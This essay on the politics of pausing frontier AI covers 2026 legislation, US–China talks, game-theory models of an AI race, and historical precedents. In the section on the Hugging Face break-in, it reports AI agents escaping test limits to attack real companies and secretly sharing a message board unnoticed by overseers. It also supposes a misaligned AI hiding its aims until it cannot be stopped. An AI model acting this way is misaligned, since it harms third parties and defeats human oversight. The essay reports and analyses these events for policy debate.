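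In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would impose a moratorium on AI data centres until national safeguards protected the public, workers and electricity customers. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Congress has not passed it. The bill would limit the growth of compute, but companies could presumably keep training models in the data centres they already have.

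The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, is much closer to a halt. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but it is roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, so the pause would stop much of the leading companies' work. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

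*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence so broadly that the permanent ban might cover a model people already use. The definition includes any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which most researchers would call AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The Standard describes a narrower definition in the House bill, which covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

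The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, asked for a "more measured approach".

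Both versions of the bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) were still in committee in late 2026. They will expire with the old Congress, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democratic majorities will help it get a hearing. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so supporters would need many Republicans.

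### Europe, China and Britain

European regulators have the clearest legal power to remove a dangerous model from sale. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may demand documents from developers of the most capable models and test those models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It may also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By default, the strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Act exempts military uses, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to use it to stop a training run.

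Chinese regulators also control release more than development. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass security assessments, which examine political content among other things. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, which are the ones that would matter most in a secret race. China's leaders could stop a company's training run if they wanted to, but these rules aren't evidence that they want to.

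Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test leading models and does so with the companies' consent, but no law lets it demand access or block a release. The government has discussed a law on the most advanced models for years but has not introduced a bill.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China later confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent, who leads on AI for the United States, said during the visit that staying ahead of China was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

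When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

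In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help with a later agreement, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as dangerous, but it wouldn't oblige either country to act on a bad test result.

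Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations, which would cover far less. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The new promise extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

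The incident channel made little visible progress in Shenzhen. The United States and China have agreed in principle to explore one, but its scope and operation remain unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

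The United States refuses to slow down AI development. Trump told the summit that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he added that people had to be careful with it. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, and in July he called for shared international rules and technical standards. His position sounds more favourable to an agreement, but he didn't offer in either statement to slow Chinese development, and a country that is behind has good reason to want rules for the country ahead.

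### Companies that would stop if others did

Several heads of AI companies say they would accept a slowdown on conditions. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said two months earlier that he would slow AI down if he could.

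Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators burden a company much less than a delay would. The other two steps would slow development, but no company can take them alone. American antitrust law might also forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down unless the government approved.

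AI companies' earlier promises to pause are a reason for caution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused some of its training in August and September after its agents had escaped their limits. But in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge so that it would have to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company has little reason to stop if it expects its rivals to continue, however dangerous it believes the technology is.

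Some employees want the government to decide for them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

### Rivalry as a problem of assurance

Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Everyone prefers to cooperate, but only if the others do. The table gives invented values for the United States and China. The first number in each cell is the American outcome, and higher numbers are better.

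| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States halts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both halt. But if one expects the other to continue, it should continue too, because it would get 2 instead of 0. Two rational governments that both want a halt can therefore keep racing indefinitely.

Suppose the United States thinks China will keep its word with probability p. Halting is then worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so halting is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. If inspections exposed cheating soon enough that halting alone was worth 1 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one-half.

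The reasoning changes if a government thinks winning the race would be better than a joint halt. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the payoff for continuing while the other country halts rises from 3 to 5, continuing is always the better choice, however much the countries trust each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would then need penalties as well as inspections. In this example, the penalty for cheating would have to be more than one unit for a joint halt to hold.

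American officials mostly talk as if they were in the second situation. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That shows rivals can agree, but both leaders already knew that nuclear war would ruin even the winner.

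### Bargaining at home and abroad

Even leaders who trusted each other would have to satisfy people at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international talks as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with each other and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that a country would ratify its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

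Suppose China would accept a halt only if the United States relaxed its chip controls by at least 5 points on a ten-point scale, but the Senate would accept a relaxation of at most 3. Then no treaty could pass, even if both presidents wanted one. A president can now offer China better chips largely on his own authority, but the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over those exports, which might widen the gap.

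A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US senators voting, which is very hard to get. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would require cuts from the United States but not from developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can easily abandon them. A halt would have to outlast several presidents.

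Domestic politics and diplomacy with China interfered with each other in November. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, telling reporters that it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. Bessent complained publicly about delays at the Commerce Department, while members of both parties demanded stricter laws. The new rule on foreign data centres then took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that domestic politics must not take the relationship hostage.

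Xi doesn't need a parliament's approval, so China's win-set is harder to observe. The army, the chip industry and local governments that want investment may still limit what he can offer. Putnam also noted that a narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that people at home would reject anything weaker. Congress's hostility to China might therefore help the United States get better terms for inspections, provided it didn't prevent a deal.

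The change of majority may widen the range of safety agreements that could win approval in the United States. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". But many Democrats also support the chip bills, so a Senate more favorable to a halt might still refuse the concessions China wanted in return.

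### Money and lobbying

Halting AI development would hurt an industry that the American economy has come to depend on. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although he thought other spending would have made up part of the difference without it. A president who ordered a halt might cause a recession before the next election, and nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented.

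The companies that would lose most from such measures lobby against them. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Senator Banks, its sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

Companies can also shape what legislators believe is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, its most important member, had privately told Representative Foster that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account of conversations that nobody put in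 writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Election spending gives individual politicians more to gain or lose from their positions on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic responded in 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, but none of this money is known to have gone towards supporting an enforced halt.

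Lobbying doesn't always work. All three chip bills got past the stage of negotiations at which the Gain AI Act was dropped a year earlier. They had support from both parties and were expected to hurt a rival, China. A halt would hurt American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, so the same coalition would probably not support it.

### Doubt about the danger

Many officials don't believe that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify a halt. Trump calls AI "almost completely good". Others argue that talk of an AI apocalypse is advertising for the industry, as Axios notes, and that governments should deal with the harm AI is doing now. Sanders admits that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but he thinks the possible loss is too large to wait and see.

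Doubt about the risk of losing control makes rivalry worse, because the lower a government thinks the risk is, the more it values winning. Suppose that being the only country with superintelligence is worth 6 if people can control it and 0 if they can't. A government that puts the chance of losing control at one-half values winning at 3, as in the first table, and should prefer a joint halt worth 4. One that puts the chance at one-sixth values winning at 5, which creates the prisoner's dilemma. If the other numbers stay the same, the dilemma arises when a government puts the chance below one-third. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, differ only moderately about the risk, and disagree about whether a halt was in their interest.

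Both governments accept that AI can cause serious incidents, or they wouldn't have agreed to discuss a channel for reporting them. But a government can prepare for hacking and accidents while believing that a superintelligence would obey it. Someone who believes this would see a report of another escaped model as a reason to improve security, and possibly to get ahead faster.

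## Can what is politically possible change in time?

Many people who think a halt is necessary but politically impossible expect governments to change their minds after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. Bostrom thinks that if a technology caused several spectacular disasters, people would see the risk clearly, and that the High-tech Panopticon would probably have wide support after the ruin of a few cities. But he warns that without unmistakable evidence, the will to act "may never materialize". Surveillance could also grow without any shock, as people accepted one convenient camera or sensor after another.

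With superintelligence, the evidence might come too late. A misaligned AI that could plan far ahead would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave openly, but people may take the damage for an ordinary software fault. Even a clear warning helps only if governments act quickly, choose measures that fit the danger and keep them in place. They have done this with mixed success after two recent shocks.

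### The laws of autumn 2001

Al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Within 17 days, the UN Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks, after the House passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Congress could act this fast partly because officials had proposals ready, including wider wiretapping powers that Congress had left out of an anti-terrorism law in 1996.

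The new powers only partly addressed the danger. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the CIA had failed to tell the FBI in time what it knew about two of the hijackers, and the Patriot Act removed some legal barriers to sharing such information. But in 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records under the act had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Stronger cockpit doors intruded on nobody and probably did more to prevent a repeat of the attacks.

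Congress had set 16 of the Patriot Act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Investigators also used the act for purposes other than fighting terrorism. One section lets them get a warrant to search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year they made 11,129 requests for these warrants or for extensions. Only 51 of the requests concerned terrorism, while most concerned drugs.

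### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs explained this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew through two world wars and the Depression. He argued that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. This is called the ratchet effect. Higgs cared more about authority than spending, because a budget can fall while the legal power remains in force. In 1917, for example, Congress passed a law giving the president control over trade with wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt used that law in 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country.

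Higgs thought powers survive because officials and businesses that benefit from them defend them, courts set precedents, and the public gets used to a larger government. The ratchet has exceptions. For instance, the United States ended nearly all wartime rationing soon after the Second World War.

The ratchet partly helps supporters of a halt to AI development, who need controls to last for decades. But it preserves the powers that somebody gains from. An intelligence agency would probably want to keep the right to question researchers, while AI companies would have a strong incentive to remove a cap on training. The controls that intrude on individuals could therefore outlast the ones that prevent the catastrophe.

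### COVID-19

In January 2020 China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later told *The Times* that he and his colleagues had thought Europeans would never accept this, until Italy locked down in March. By early April about half the world's population was under some form of lockdown. Six months earlier, World Health Organization guidance on flu pandemics had advised against quarantining people who had merely been exposed to an infected person.

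Lockdowns suited the danger, since keeping people apart slows a respiratory virus, but their value depended on timing. New Zealand locked down with about 200 known cases and had only around 50 Covid deaths by the end of 2021. Many countries waited longer. If infections double every three days, as they did in many early outbreaks, a two-week delay leads to about 25 times as many infections. Governments also closed playgrounds and had surfaces disinfected, but did little about ventilation.

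The pandemic restrictions were much less lasting than the laws of 2001. England dropped its last legal restrictions in February 2022, and China abandoned its zero-COVID policy that December after street protests. Some American states even weakened their public health powers. At least 26 had passed laws doing so by September 2021, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. A future American governor might therefore find it harder to respond to a pandemic than governors did in 2020.

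An agency's collection of Americans' phone records probably lasted longer than school closures mainly because far fewer people noticed it. If so, a cap on AI training should last longer than a lockdown, because most people would never come into contact with it. But the companies and investors it would affect are much better organised than parents.

Countries also took far longer to agree on a treaty than to lock down. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and it gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns. The Security Council had acted within weeks in 2001, but its order required the major powers to give up little. A halt to AI would require the United States and China to give up a great deal, so the pandemic agreement is the better precedent.

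### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 partly test whether a warning shot from AI would have a similar effect. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the test prompted the agents to attempt advanced hacking, but they went on to attack a real company. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI noticed only after the break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

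No deaths have been reported. The agents were doing a version of what their test asked for, so someone who doubts the larger danger can call the break-in a badly run experiment. It was much smaller and easier to dispute than the spectacular, unmistakable disasters Bostrom had in mind.

Legislators reacted quickly at first. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bill on security standards for AI agents followed in early September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

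The heads of the AI companies changed their public position in September. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of the month, the White House got companies to sign its voluntary accord. Days later it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by the end of January.

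None of this was binding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after the companies' September statements there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. By 3 December, 135 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, three times as long as Congress took to pass the Patriot Act after 9/11.

### What the incidents did and did not cause

The incidents prompted some of the response. In November, 26 members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety. In their founding statement, they gave the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Seven of the members are Republicans, which is notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

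Other measures predate the break-in. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting, to June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* dates Trump's order on voluntary testing to 2 June. The incidents may have helped such measures advance, but they can't have prompted them.

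A single resignation may have mattered as much as the hacking. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Anonymous sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said his departure had largely motivated a safety bill that senators from both parties were working on. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also places the companies' call for a slowdown after his warning. Outsiders can't tell how much the hacking contributed to the bill or to the call for a slowdown.

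Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). He attributes it to a decision to require better safeguards first. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so he had a reason not to blame a safety incident.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum for the chip bills grew after revelations that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive. The Chip Security Act may therefore become law because of a spy scandal. This complicates plans that rely on warning shots, but it suggests that having a bill ready is useful, since an unexpected event can create the chance to pass it.

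Voters' views on AI are also hard to judge. In one exit poll from the midterm elections, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined the two issues, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some of that 56 per cent were probably thinking about electricity bills.

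It can also be hard to tell whether AI was involved in an event. In November computer failures halted American air travel and disrupted some banking services. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the top homeland security official blamed ageing computers, not cyberattacks. If the official is right, people who blamed AI were mistaken. Next time officials could make the opposite mistake and blame old machines for a real attack.

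### A response to the wrong danger

The measures that legislators proposed after the break-in fit it rather poorly. The Kill Switch Act covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to customers. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so, going by Broadband Breakfast's account, the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

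Legislators also tended to treat the break-in as a problem of computer security and compensation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability is a sensible remedy for a hacked company, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Senators at the hearing also disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

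Yudkowsky expected something like this in 2021. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked whether campaigners could slow AI by making the public afraid of it, as public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had steered that opposition, and that it allowed no exceptions for good uses and drove research into other countries. He thought officials might turn fear of AI into a reason to build their own AGI first. Trump's talk of winning the race to superintelligence is close to that prediction, though he had wanted to beat China long before the break-in.

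### Asking for enough, or for what is attainable

A warning shot may never come, or may lead to the wrong measures, so campaigners have to decide what to ask for now. One group wants to ask openly for measures that would be sufficient to prevent a catastrophe, and accepts Critch's point that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI described candid communication as a way to bring its main ideas into the Overton window. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says its sample treaty is meant to show that a global halt is possible.

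Their best evidence comes from Britain. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of ControlAI writes that he was advised to talk to politicians about current problems instead of extinction. He reports that the group ignored the advice, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and won the support of 112 for a campaign about binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence. This shows that politicians can endorse such concerns without ruining their careers. But signing up to a campaign requires little of them, those who agreed to a briefing may have been sympathetic already, and the British government has still not introduced a bill.

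Modest demands can also fail. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that even California's SB 1047 provoked fierce opposition and never became law. If the industry fights a mild bill that hard, campaigners have less to lose by asking for a pause.

The other group would seek small gains first. In *tlevin's shortform*, the forum writer tlevin says he thinks campaigners rely too much on the Overton window and forget that a radical demand can discredit everyone associated with it. In his experience, effective people in Washington look for small gains that are good in themselves and reduce what they must ask for later. Such gains are also hard to reverse, which helps the campaigners. He says he knows of little systematic evidence for either strategy.

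In two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, published in 2022 with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical aims. If the same is true of AI, demanding a halt won't by itself make an audit law look more reasonable. However, the participants were ordinary people, and legislators, who are used to bargaining, may respond differently.

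Both groups can cite California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker law by the same legislator a year later. Those who favour small steps can argue that the smaller demand succeeded after the larger one failed. Those who favour asking for more can argue that the governor needed something to sign after the veto, and that without SB 1047 the second law would have looked like the extreme option. One state's experience isn't enough evidence to show which group is right.

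The two strategies conflict less when different people pursue them. Sanders can demand a ban while Lieu negotiates over a shutdown power. They conflict more when a single organisation supports both a halt and an audit bill, because opponents of the bill can quote the organisation's support for a halt, and the organisation would be misleading lawmakers if it presented the bill as enough.

### Capacity or false security

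Whether small steps help depends on how they affect later efforts. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* warns that companies and governments make token gestures towards safety that reduce the pressure for stronger measures. The White House accord could have this effect. A senator who hears that every leading company has an external auditor may conclude that the problem is being handled, although an auditor can't stop a company in another country, or even the company that pays it.

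A useful half-measure creates something that a halt would need later, such as a chip register, trained inspectors, legal authority or evidence about what models can do. MIRI's proposed Off Switch is meant to do this on a large scale, and MIRI says its monitoring would also help against misuse. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the argument for an immediate halt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but according to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he still thinks the option to slow down later would be extremely valuable. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for something similar in a 2026 open letter. In the passage Larsen quotes, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to use those tools.

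By this test the Chip Security Act is more useful than the accord, although its sponsors don't want a halt. It would give officials practice in locating chips, whatever they later decided to do with the information. Reporting rules are somewhere in between. They don't stop anything, but a stronger law would be easier to justify if audits showed that companies' safeguards were failing.

Building capacity also takes attention away from persuading policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that such persuasion now does more good than further research, because Anthropic's model Fable 5 opened only a brief window of attention. If so, another year spent perfecting inspection methods might leave governments able to check an agreement but not persuaded to sign one. It is just as possible that leaders will suddenly want a halt, need inspectors within weeks, and not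 have them.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

Governments could also sign an agreement now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. They might accept this more readily than an immediate halt, because any sacrifice would come later, if at all. If the event occurred, they wouldn't have to negotiate in a panic. Scher and colleagues have already drafted an agreement that could serve as the starting point, though they want governments to bring it into force without waiting for such an event.

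An invented example shows how much preparation could help. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a clear warning comes before a catastrophe, a 40 per cent chance that governments then choose strong enough measures, and a 50 per cent chance that they put them in place in time. Waiting for the warning would then succeed in 10 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If an agreement prepared in advance raised the chance of choosing strong enough measures to 60 per cent and the chance of acting in time to 90 per cent, waiting would succeed in 27 per cent of cases. Preparation could not raise the total above 50 per cent, because in half of cases no warning comes.

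A trigger could also be something other than a disaster, such as the result of a capability test or the completion of a new model. In his second essay, Amodei suggests requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A pause that applies to every model requires neither a warning shot nor proof that the latest model is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That depends on the judgement of one official, who would serve a president who had promised to win the race. COVID-19 showed how weak such a trigger can be. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when it knew of only 98 cases outside China. The declaration gave governments advice but no binding duties, and most did little until March.

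The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a stronger trigger. If any of the main parties complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An AI agreement could work the same way, with training stopping after a complaint unless both the United States and China agreed to let it continue. This would also get around the veto over inspections in MIRI's draft.

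But Russia and China, which had accepted the procedure in 2015, refused to recognise the result. A government that disliked a halt could do the same, or leave the agreement when the trigger looked close. Anthropic did something similar when it weakened its own promise to pause before it had ever had to stop. The agreement would be harder to abandon if inspectors were already at the data centres when the trigger came, because a government would have to expel them in public before it could start training again.
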